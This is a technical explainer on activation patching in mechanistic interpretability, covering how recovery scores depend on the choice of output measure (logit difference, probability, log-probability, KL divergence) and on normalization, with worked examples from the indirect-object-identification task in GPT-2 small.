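# How normalization choices distort measured causal effects in neural networks

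## Patching experiments and the recovery score

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites some of its internal values (the activations) with values from another source, and measures how far the output moves. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the computations inside trained networks. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, though some writers use those names only for particular variants.

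Researchers usually report the result as a fraction. In a well-known example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that a small part of the language model GPT-2 small achieved 87% of the whole model's performance on a grammatical task. To calculate that figure, they had to choose what to measure at the output and what to count as zero, then divide and average over many prompts. A different choice at any step can change the percentage for the same network and intervention.

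### Logits and the indirect object task

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score for coming next. This raw score is the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so a token t with logit z(t) gets the probability

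p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)),

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. Adding 1 to all the logits multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor and leaves every probability where it was. For this reason, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out, a single logit has an arbitrary baseline. The difference between two logits has no such problem. Because the two probabilities share a denominator, z(a) − z(b) equals the logarithm of p(a)/p(b). At a logit difference of 2 the first token is about 7.4 times as probable as the second, and at 0 the two are equally probable.

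Wang and colleagues studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the natural next word, "Mary", is the indirect object. It can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The usual output measure, before any normalization, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. A logit difference of 3.56 means that the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "to".

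Researchers still use the task on GPT-2 small, which has only 117 million parameters, and on much larger models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran it on four models of up to 8 billion parameters in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and used the same John and Mary sentence.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

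*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a patching experiment as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered prompt that calls for a different answer or for no particular answer. In the patched run, the model processes the altered prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one chosen place with the stored clean one, and the rest of the computation continues from there.

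The altered prompt should differ from the original in only one respect. Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer and turns the logit difference negative. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a third name instead ("Sally gave a drink to"), which leaves John and Mary roughly equally probable. In both designs, the two prompts share their language, their grammar and the need for a name at the end. A component that handles only these features has similar activations in both runs, so patching it has little effect, and the experiment measures only the effect of the changed name.

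Take the third-name design with round numbers. The clean run has a logit difference of 2 and the corrupted run has 0. The researcher copies the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) from the clean run into the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises to 1. The unnormalized effect of the patch is 1, in units of logit difference. The distance between the two reference runs, the gap, is 2. The recovery score is the effect divided by the gap:

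recovery score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 0.50.

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it restored the full clean value. A patch can score 0.50 by damaging the model, so that score doesn't necessarily mean that half the mechanism was restored. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, the logit difference runs from −x to x. Nanda observes in *Attribution Patching* that setting all the logits to zero then "recovers" 50%, because a model with no information about either name has a logit difference of 0, exactly halfway between the two.

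### Denoising and noising

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. If noising a head in the running example lowers the logit difference from 2 to 1.7, the unnormalized effect is −0.3. The score formula gives 0.85, meaning that 85% of the gap remains and noising the head removed the other 15%.

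Denoising and noising can disagree about how much a component matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third, and the behaviour requires both. Denoising misses A, because restoring A alone in the corrupted run leaves B corrupted, so A scores 0. Noising detects A, because corrupting it alone in the clean run destroys the behaviour completely. If either component is enough, the results are reversed. Restoring A then recovers the behaviour fully, while corrupting A does no harm because B still works.

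Real models contain arrangements close to the second kind. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues identified heads that copy the right name to the output, which they called Name Mover Heads. When they disabled all of these heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A small noising effect is therefore weak evidence that a component was unused in the intact model.

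### From one component to a whole circuit

Researchers patch heads one at a time to find components that seem to matter for a task. Together these components form a proposed circuit, a subset of the model's components, or of the connections between them, that supposedly carries out the task. Researchers then test whether the circuit is enough on its own. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. To test it, they ran the model on clean prompts, kept the circuit intact, and ablated only the attention heads outside it, not other kinds of layer. Ablating an activation means replacing it with a value meant to remove its information. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, while other studies use zeros or activations from a corrupted prompt.

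Hanna and colleagues apply the same idea to the connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. Each component's input is the sum of the signals that earlier components send it. The researcher lets the current signal through for connections inside the circuit and substitutes the signal from the corrupted run for connections outside it. A circuit containing every connection therefore reproduces the clean run, and the "empty circuit", in which everything is ablated, reproduces the corrupted run. This allows a single patched head and a whole circuit to be measured on the same scale. If the ablation uses averages instead, the empty circuit is a state that no actual prompt produces.

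A researcher could instead restore the circuit's activations in a corrupted run and see whether the behaviour comes back. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this test is easier to pass than ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run. The restored activations come from a run of the intact model, so they carry information that reached them through parts outside the circuit, which ablation would have removed.

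The stricter test remains standard practice, but it also has a weakness, because it alters the inputs to the components that stay in the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automatic search methods had found for four tasks, including IOI. It scored them using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less often on new prompts. The score was not divided by any gap, so a better denominator would not have prevented this result.

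### The two-point and one-point scores

The recovery score of a circuit usually carries the name faithfulness. Write m for the output measure averaged over prompts, G for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for the empty circuit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a score with two reference points, which Mueller and colleagues adopted for their benchmark:

two-point score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

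The original IOI study had a single reference point. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit's mean logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, a shortfall of 13%, and hence the 87%. The circuit's own value is then 3.10, and the calculation amounts to

one-point score = m(C) / m(G) = 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87.

The two formulas behave differently when the scale of m changes. Replace m by a·m + b, where a is any number other than zero. In the two-point score the b cancels within each subtraction and the a cancels in the division, so the score stays exactly as it was. The one-point score becomes (a·m(C) + b) / (a·m(G) + b). Rescaling alone still cancels, but a shift does not, unless circuit and full model have the same value to begin with. Here is the running example again, with the clean run as the full model, the corrupted run as the empty circuit, and 1 as the circuit's value:

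| Change to the output measure | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Two-point score | One-point score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 added | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 subtracted | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Shifts of this size do occur. Nanda reports that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" whatever the prompt, against a total logit difference of about 3. The bias lowers every logit difference by about 1 when "Mary" is the right answer, as in the last row, and raises it by about 1 when "John" is. To correct for this, Nanda runs every prompt in two versions, one with each name as the right answer, so that the bias averages out.

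There is something to be said for the one-point score all the same. Zero is a meaningful value of the logit difference, the point at which both names are equally probable, and the one-point score is simply the two-point score with the empty circuit assumed to sit there. The two agree when m(∅) really is 0, as in the first row of the table. When it is not, they differ by

m(∅) · (m(G) − m(C)) / (m(G) · (m(G) − m(∅))),

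which is small for a circuit that nearly matches the full model. Had the empty circuit in the IOI study stood at 1, the 87% would have become 82%; at −1, it would have become 90%. The study's ablation values came from sentences with three unrelated names, so the true figure was probably not far from zero. For a circuit that recovers half of the behaviour the same assumption carries much more weight.

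### Why researchers normalize, and what the score does not guarantee

The simplest reason for dividing is that output measures come in different units. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits on six tasks, some scored by logit difference and some by a difference in probabilities. In one of the latter, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, and the score is always between −1 and 1. A drop of 0.4 would be severe on that task but minor on the IOI scale. Hanna and colleagues normalized to compare results across tasks. The same reasoning applies to prompts within a task, since a model's logit difference can be large on one sentence and small on another.

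Percentages are also easier to read. Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as the difference between model and circuit performance, but Mueller and colleagues preferred a ratio because it gives 0 and 1 a meaning. Marks and colleagues read the score as the proportion of the model's performance that a circuit explains. By that reading, their 86-node circuit for subject–verb agreement, with a faithfulness of 0.21, explains about a fifth of the model's performance. Percentages also make convenient thresholds. Hanna and colleagues, for example, looked for circuits with 1–2% of the connections that recovered at least 85% of performance.

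The recovery score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, even though it is described as a proportion. Zhang and Nanda write that their normalized effect "typically" lies in that range, but the formula does not guarantee this. In the running example, a patch that moves the logit difference to −0.5 scores −0.25, and one that moves it to 3 scores 1.50. A negative score also means different things in the two formulas. Suppose the logit difference is −2 for the empty circuit, −1 for the circuit and 2 for the full model. The one-point score is −0.50, because the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit, while the two-point score is 0.25, because the circuit has covered a quarter of the distance from the empty circuit to the full model.

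Some heads in GPT-2 small reduce the logit difference in favor of the correct name, so a circuit that omits them can have a larger logit difference than the full model and score above 1. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this can also give an incomplete circuit a perfect score. If the helpful components add 4 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 2, the full model's total is 2. A circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones also totals 2, so it scores 1.

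Published values go well outside the unit range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024)

 is a case in point: the circuit that its authors found for one type of sentence had a faithfulness of 3.48. Mueller and colleagues, who summarize faithfulness over many circuit sizes, concede that they cannot put bounds on their summary measures without losing information. On single prompts the figures can lose all resemblance to a proportion. When Miller and colleagues computed the one-point score of the IOI circuit sentence by sentence, a few sentences came out in the tens of thousands of percent, which can only happen where the full model's own logit difference, the number in the denominator, is close to zero.

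## Logit difference and probability as output measures

Shifting or rescaling the output measure leaves the two-point score unchanged. Going from logit difference to probability does more than shift or rescale, because it bends the scale. Suppose for simplicity that the vocabulary holds only two tokens, the right name and the wrong one, and write x for their logit difference. The softmax formula then reduces to

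p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

an S-shaped curve that is steep around x = 0 and nearly flat a few units away on either side.

In the running example, the logit difference is 2 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, which gives a recovery score of 0.50. The right name's probabilities in those runs are 0.881, 0.500 and 0.731, so the probability recovery is

(0.731 − 0.500) / (0.881 − 0.500) = 0.61.

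The two measures differ more when the model is more confident. If the logit difference is 8 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 4 in the patched run, the logit-difference recovery is still 0.50. The corresponding probabilities are 0.9997, 0.500 and 0.982, which give a recovery of 0.96. Subtracting the wrong name's probability from the right name's doesn't change this recovery, because with two tokens the result is 2p − 1, which rescales and shifts p.

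| Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Logit-difference recovery | Probability recovery | Log-probability recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0 | −8 | −4 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The first three columns are logit differences. Normalization makes all three recovery scores 0 when the patched run matches one reference run and 1 when it matches the other, but it does not force them to agree between those points.

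### Saturation

The slope of the curve of probability against logit difference is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the two names are equally probable and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same small change in logit difference moves the probability about 25 times less in the second case. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. If the other logits stay the same, adding 2 multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 88% but one of 0.15% to only 1.1%. In their plot for GPT-2 medium completing "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the logit difference rises modestly around layer 17 while the probability jumps, and after layer 18 the probability levels off.

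Probability is also insensitive to changes in the logit when it is close to zero. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports the effect of one ablation in both logits and probability. In a model that fills in number puzzles, the researchers replaced the activations of neurons tied to its next move with their averages. Over 1,000 board states, the correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. From a starting probability of 0.60, a fall of 5 logits would also have lowered the probability by 0.59, so the drop in probability alone isn't enough to distinguish a strong ablation from one more than twice as strong.

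In many datasets, most examples fall on a flat part of the curve relating logit difference to probability. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of how models judge moral scenarios, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the examples, so the study used a logit-based measure.

### Components that hurt the answer

When the right answer's probability is already near zero, measuring changes in probability makes it hard to detect components that lower that answer's logit. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping the names, the original right name kept an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower the average by at most 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads, which put the lower cutoff at −0.027. A harmful head therefore had to remove nearly all of the remaining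 probability to be counted, and one of the two that Wang and colleagues had identified narrowly missed the cutoff, with an effect of −0.022.

The corruption method determines how much further the probability of the correct name can fall. Adding random noise to the repeated name left that probability at 0.13, while substituting three unrelated names left it at 0.0005. With the substituted names, neither harmful head showed up when measured by probability, but both still did when measured by logit difference, which has no lower bound.

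Noising has the same problem when the probability is already near 1. Suppose a head subtracts 2 from the logit difference of the confident model above. Removing the head raises the logit difference from 8 to 10 but raises the probability by only 0.0003.

### Adding up effects

Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and the model computes the logits from the final total. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but not to a probability. They imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It raises the logit difference in Mary's favor by 1 whatever else the researcher has patched, but its effect on the probability depends on all the other patches.

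Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, and together add 4. Their effects are additive on the logit scale, but not on the probability scale. Starting from a logit difference of 0, either head alone raises the probability by 0.38, and both together raise it by 0.48, less than the sum of 0.76, so the heads look like substitutes. Starting from −4, either head alone raises it by 0.10, and both together raise it by 0.48, more than twice the sum of 0.20, so the heads look as if they depend on each other.

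In practice, logit differences are only approximately additive, because later components react to earlier ones and a final normalization layer rescales the total. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if a researcher splits an internal state into perpendicular parts and patches each one separately, the effects sum, to first order, to the effect of patching the entire state. "To first order" means ignoring squares and higher powers of the change. For small enough changes, the same would hold for any smooth measure, including probability. The logit difference has the advantage that, at least close to the output, the linear approximation stays accurate for larger changes.

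### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 how much the output measure can affect a conclusion about a real model. Kevin Meng and colleagues had proposed a year earlier that models such as GPT-2 XL retrieve a fact while processing the last token of its subject, for example the end of "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". To test whether the evidence for this depended on the output measure, Zhang and Nanda put together 145 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same length but different answers. The Eiffel Tower prompt, for example, was paired with one about the Kinkakuji Temple. On average, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a probability of 49.0% and a logit 6.85 higher than that of the other prompt's answer.

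They corrupted the prompts in two ways. Token replacement swapped the subject for the one in the partner prompt. The other method added Gaussian noise, with a spread based on three times the normal variation, to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens. Noise has no corresponding wrong answer, so they still used the partner's answer as the wrong token. They then restored the clean outputs of the MLPs, the components that process each token position separately, in windows of five adjacent layers and at every position.

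For each measure, they added up the patching effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Each ratio compares two places in the prompt on one scale, so the 4.33 does not mean that probability effects were 4.33 times as large as logit-difference effects. It also does not give the last token's share of the model's recall, because the windows overlap and most layers are counted several times in the sums. Under noise, which place matters more depends on the measure.

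The disagreement more likely comes from the curve relating logit difference to probability than from Zhang and Nanda's choice to divide only the logit-difference effects by the gap. That choice can't explain it, because a gap common to both sites would cancel out of the ratio. In the two-token simplification, if a corrupted run starts at a logit difference of −6.85, a patch that adds 3 logits raises the probability by 0.02, and one that adds 6 raises it by 0.30. Doubling the effect in logits here multiplies the effect in probability by 15, so the strongest sites stand out much more when effects are measured in probability.

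The pattern held for other window sizes and for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Both models are old, but newer language models also use softmax to turn logits into probabilities.

### What the logit difference leaves out

With a full vocabulary, the right name's probability depends on a second quantity. Write M for the combined probability of the two names. Then

p(right) = M / (1 + exp(−x)),

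and the logit difference x carries no information about M. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference would correspond to a probability of 97% if only the two names existed, about twice the actual average.

Researchers often want to leave M out. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. The head makes the model more likely to output a name but doesn't affect which one, so its measured effect on the logit difference is correctly zero.

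The logit difference can rise even when both answers become unlikely. Suppose a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.50 to 0.002 and the wrong name's from 0.05 to 0.0001. The logit difference rises from 2.3 to 3.0, although the model now almost never gives either answer. Damage that only flattens the model's preferences can also raise the logit difference, as with the zeroed logits that "recover" 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this by reporting the log-probability of each answer alongside the logit difference.

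Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) check M directly in *Test, then Route*. They patched models that were following rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and counted a switch from one answer to the other only if the two answers kept a combined probability of at least 0.30. As a control, they patched in a random vector of matching size, which switched the answer only about 2% of the time under this threshold. They did not apply the threshold to their recovery score, which was an ordinary logit-difference recovery.

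*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) calls M the "anchor mass" and reports signs that it was low for the answers under study. The paper checks whether this distorted the results by sampling full responses and having another model grade them. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect at two training stages, and both put it close to zero at a third. This agreement supports the measured direction in this case, but gives less support for the measured size.

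The result also depends on which wrong token the researcher picks. Suppose the right name's logit is 4 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. One wrong name has a logit of 2 in all three runs, and another has logits of 3, 3 and 2. The patch recovers 0.50 of the lost logit difference if the researcher uses the first wrong name, and 1.00 with the second. Mueller and colleagues concede that no output measure is perfect and that the measure partly defines the task. They note that if the altered prompt brings in a random name, the task becomes preferring the right name to that random name.

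Averaging over several wrong tokens avoids having to pick a single one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has ten possible answers and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine from the logit of the original answer. However, an irrelevant word with a very low logit counts as much in the average as a serious competitor. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by averaging only the highest-scoring words in each of its two sets. It kept the full average, which was stable across models, and rejected a probability version because that version squeezed the values together.

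*Rule vs. Consequence* instead adds up the probabilities within each set of answers before taking logarithms, so that likely words count for more. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes summing logits for singular and plural verbs. This is riskier because, if one set is larger than the other, adding 1 to every logit changes the measure without changing any prediction. Subtraction then fails to remove the arbitrary baseline, unless the software centers the logits first.

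### Log-probability as a compromise

The log-probability of the right answer can be computed without choosing a wrong token for comparison. When the probability is near 0, log-probability changes almost one for one with the right answer's logit, so it has no lower bound. When the probability is near 1, log-probability flattens because it can't rise above 0. The table of recovery scores shows both properties, with log-probability close to the logit difference in the third row and close to probability in the second.

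*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used log-probability because accuracy was uninformative at both extremes of performance. The mean log-probability was −7.44 on an arithmetic task (a probability of about 0.06%) and −0.83 on a copying task (about 44%). When the model is nearly always wrong, accuracy can't fall much further, and when it is nearly always right, a large loss of confidence may not change any of its top answers. However, log-probability can't distinguish a component that favors Mary over John from one that makes both names more likely at the expense of other words.

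### The case for probability, and current practice

The main argument for probability is that the model's behavior depends on it. When a model samples from its output distribution, a token's probability determines how often it is produced, and a large change in the logit difference between two very unlikely tokens has no visible effect. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) expresses the effect of modest changes on the prediction as a sum over pairs of tokens. Each pair's squared change in logit difference is weighted by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so pairs of unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing.

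On this view, the flat ends of the curve are accurate, because a fall in logit difference from 8 to 4 hardly matters to someone who reads one answer. But the same fall raises the probability of the wrong name from 0.03% to 1.8%, a factor of more than 50, which is a large effect for someone studying rare errors.

Probability is also the more natural choice when many answers are correct, such as all the years after 1741, because their probabilities, unlike their logits, have a meaningful sum. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the logit difference for IOI and summed probabilities for year completion and most of its verb-agreement tasks, where it treats a logit difference between two tokens as only an approximation.

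Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since doing so takes little time compared with running the model. Where the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most because it is graded, roughly linear in what components add, and specific to the choice under study. For finding components, the case for the logit difference seems stronger than the case for probability, provided that researchers also check M.

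Researchers have not settled on one measure. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses the logit difference, as does *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on that benchmark. Wu and colleagues use the difference in probabilities as their main measure, as does *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

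Several recent studies use both measures for different purposes. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses probabilities to measure how far an irrelevant number pulls a model's answer, and a logit difference to find the components involved. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, uses a logit difference to measure the model's preference among candidate answers and a probability gap to measure how strongly the model suppresses the correct one.

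### Averaged log-odds and averaged probabilities

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). The logit difference between two names is the logarithm of the odds of the correct one, given that the output is one of the two. A patch's effect on the logit difference is therefore a log odds ratio, which medical statisticians use to measure the effect of a treatment. Combining groups can change an odds ratio even when it is the same in each group. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example in which a treatment multiplies the odds by 5 in each of two groups, but by only 4.1 in the two groups combined.

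In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) give weights for averaging subgroup effects into the overall effect when the effect is measured as a difference or ratio of probabilities. They show that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio, which is therefore called noncollapsible.

An example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) applies directly to patching. Suppose a patch adds exactly 1 to the logit difference on two prompts, from −1.5 to −0.5 on the first and from 0.5 to 1.5 on the second. The average effect is 1. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.402 before the patch and 0.598 after it, and converting these back to log-odds gives an effect of only 0.79. If the logit differences started at −4 and 4, the same patch effect of 1 would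 be measured as 0.08.

A constant effect always shrinks in this way when the starting points differ, which *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) proves using the curvature of the S-shaped function. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) states that noncollapsibility moves an effect towards zero but never reverses its sign.

When a patch raises the logit difference on some prompts and lowers it on others, the mean logit difference and the mean probability can move in opposite directions. Suppose a patch lowers the logit difference from 8 to 4 on one prompt and raises it from −1 to 1 on another. The mean logit difference falls by 1, while the mean probability of the correct name rises by 0.22. Both averages are correct, but they weight the prompts differently. A one-logit change has the same effect on the mean logit difference wherever it occurs, whereas it changes the mean probability most on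 prompts where the logit difference is near zero.

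## KL divergence as an output measure

To use logit difference or probability, a researcher has to name the tokens that count as right or wrong. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two runs over the whole vocabulary instead. If P(t) is the probability of token t in the clean run and Q(t) its probability in another run, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t)),

where the sum runs over every token. Each term is the log-probability that a token loses between the clean run and the other one, multiplied by its clean probability. The total is zero if the two runs agree on every token and positive otherwise.

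Zhang and Nanda define the unnormalized effect of a patch as the divergence that it removes, KL(clean‖corrupted) − KL(clean‖patched). Dividing by the divergence of the corrupted run gives

KL recovery = 1 − KL(clean‖patched) / KL(clean‖corrupted).

This is the two-point score with −KL as the output measure, because the clean run then has the value 0 and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is KL(clean‖corrupted). For a circuit, the full model replaces the clean run and the empty circuit replaces the corrupted run. A related score, "loss recovered", uses cross-entropy loss instead of KL.

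In the running example, which has a vocabulary of only two names, the logit difference is 2 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run, and 1 in the patched run. The KL divergence from the clean run is 0.328 for the corrupted run and 0.067 for the patched run, so the unnormalized effect is 0.261 and the KL recovery is 0.80. The same patch recovers 0.50 of the logit difference and 0.61 of the probability.

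### Quadratic growth near the clean output

KL recovery is higher because KL is very flat around the clean output. When the logit difference of the patched run changes slightly, KL changes at a rate equal to the patched probability of the right name minus its clean probability. At the clean output that rate is zero, and it grows as the two runs move apart. For a small error d in the logit difference, this gives

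KL ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · d²,

where p is the clean probability. Halving the error therefore leaves about a quarter of the divergence and removes about three quarters. The running example removes slightly more, 80%, because p(1 − p) rises from 0.105 at a logit difference of 2 to 0.25 at 0, so the approximation understates the divergence of the corrupted run.

KL over the full vocabulary is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the clean probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change this variance, so KL doesn't have the arbitrary baseline of a single logit.

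The same change in logits can change KL divergence by very different amounts, depending on the starting logits. Suppose a head adds 0.3 to the logit difference. Restoring it in the corrupted run moves the logit difference from 0 to 0.3 and recovers 31% of the divergence. Corrupting it in the clean run moves the logit difference from 2 to 1.7 and lowers KL recovery by less than 2%. In both experiments, the head accounts for 15% of the gap in logit difference. A small KL effect under noising is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, even if no other components compensate for it.

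### Overshoot

A patch can also push the logit difference past its clean value. Recovery scores based on logit difference or probability keep rising when this happens, while KL recovery falls:

| Patched logit difference | Logit-difference recovery | Probability recovery | KL(clean‖patched) | KL recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.50 | −0.61 | 0.829 | −1.53 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.328 | 0.00 |
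| 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.067 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.19 | 0.041 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 0.130 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.31 | 0.352 | −0.07 |

KL recovery cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when the patched run reproduces the clean distribution exactly. That suits a researcher who wants a circuit to imitate the model rather than outperform it. However, the score alone doesn't show whether a run falls short of the clean value or overshoots it. A patched logit difference of 1.2 has the same KL recovery as one of 3, to within 0.001, although the first falls short by 40% of the gap and the second overshoots by 50%.

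Noising makes this ambiguity worse because KL is zero at the clean output, so any change to the output can only increase it. The divergence is 0.0051 when corrupting a helpful head lowers the logit difference from 2 to 1.7, and 0.0044 when corrupting a harmful head raises it from 2 to 2.3.

In denoising, the unnormalized effect is negative when a patch moves the output further from the clean run. Using KL on IOI, Zhang and Nanda detected both heads that reduce the logit difference in favor of the correct name, whether they corrupted the prompts by swapping names or by adding noise. With probability, they missed one of these heads when they swapped names. Under noise, though, an early head that helps on clean prompts also had a clearly negative effect when measured with KL or probability. Its effect on logit difference was negative too, but smaller. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise broke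 the head's normal behavior, in which case changing the output measure wouldn't fix the problem.

### Changes among the other tokens

KL has an exact decomposition that shows what it adds to the logit difference. Write M, as before, for the combined probability of the two names in the clean run. The divergence is the sum of three parts:

- the divergence between the clean and patched values of M, treating "one of the two names" and "any other word" as the only outcomes
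- M times the divergence between the two names, given that the output is one of them
- 1 − M times the divergence among all the other words, given that the output is one of those

The logit difference affects only the second part. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of about 49% on the IOI task, so roughly half of the weight in KL falls on words that the logit difference does not include.

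This makes KL useful for detecting damage. In the earlier example, a patch raises the logit difference while making both names very unlikely. If the other words keep their relative probabilities, the patched run has a KL divergence of 2.7 from the clean run, so a researcher would notice the damage immediately.

KL divergence also mixes changes that matter for the task with changes that don't. Suppose M is 0.5 in both the clean and the corrupted run, and a patch fully restores the logit difference but lowers M to 0.3. Its KL recovery is 0.47. A second patch that leaves M unchanged and restores only a quarter of the logit difference scores 0.49. A researcher who wants to know how the model chooses between Mary and John would rank the first patch higher.

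A head that raises the logits of all names equally affects KL divergence but not the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda note that it affects KL only if the experiment changes the head's activation. Prompt pairs that differ by one name therefore keep much of the irrelevant change out of KL, while random noise or average activations keep out less.

### The order of the two distributions

KL is not symmetric. KL(clean‖patched) weights each token by its clean probability, while KL(patched‖clean) uses the patched probability. In the running example, reversing the order only changes the recovery from 0.80 to 0.81.

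The order of the two distributions matters much more when a patch makes the model produce something it would almost never have said. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million in the clean run and 10% in the patched run, and all other tokens shrink in proportion. KL(clean‖patched) is about 0.11, whereas KL(patched‖clean) is about 1.06. Zhang and Nanda put the clean run first, which is the usual order. This order gives a large divergence when the patched run loses the model's likely answers, but a much smaller one when it adds answers that were very unlikely in the clean run.

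### A zero gradient at the clean output

Patching every connection in a large model separately takes a long time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient, the slope of the output measure with respect to that activation. These estimates can be rough with any measure. In the 2023 paper *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects.

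With KL, the standard version estimates an effect of zero for every connection, because it takes the gradient in the clean run, where KL is at its minimum and its slope is zero in every direction. Hanna and colleagues give this as a reason for using integrated gradients, which average the slope over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. The slope is generally not zero away from the clean input.

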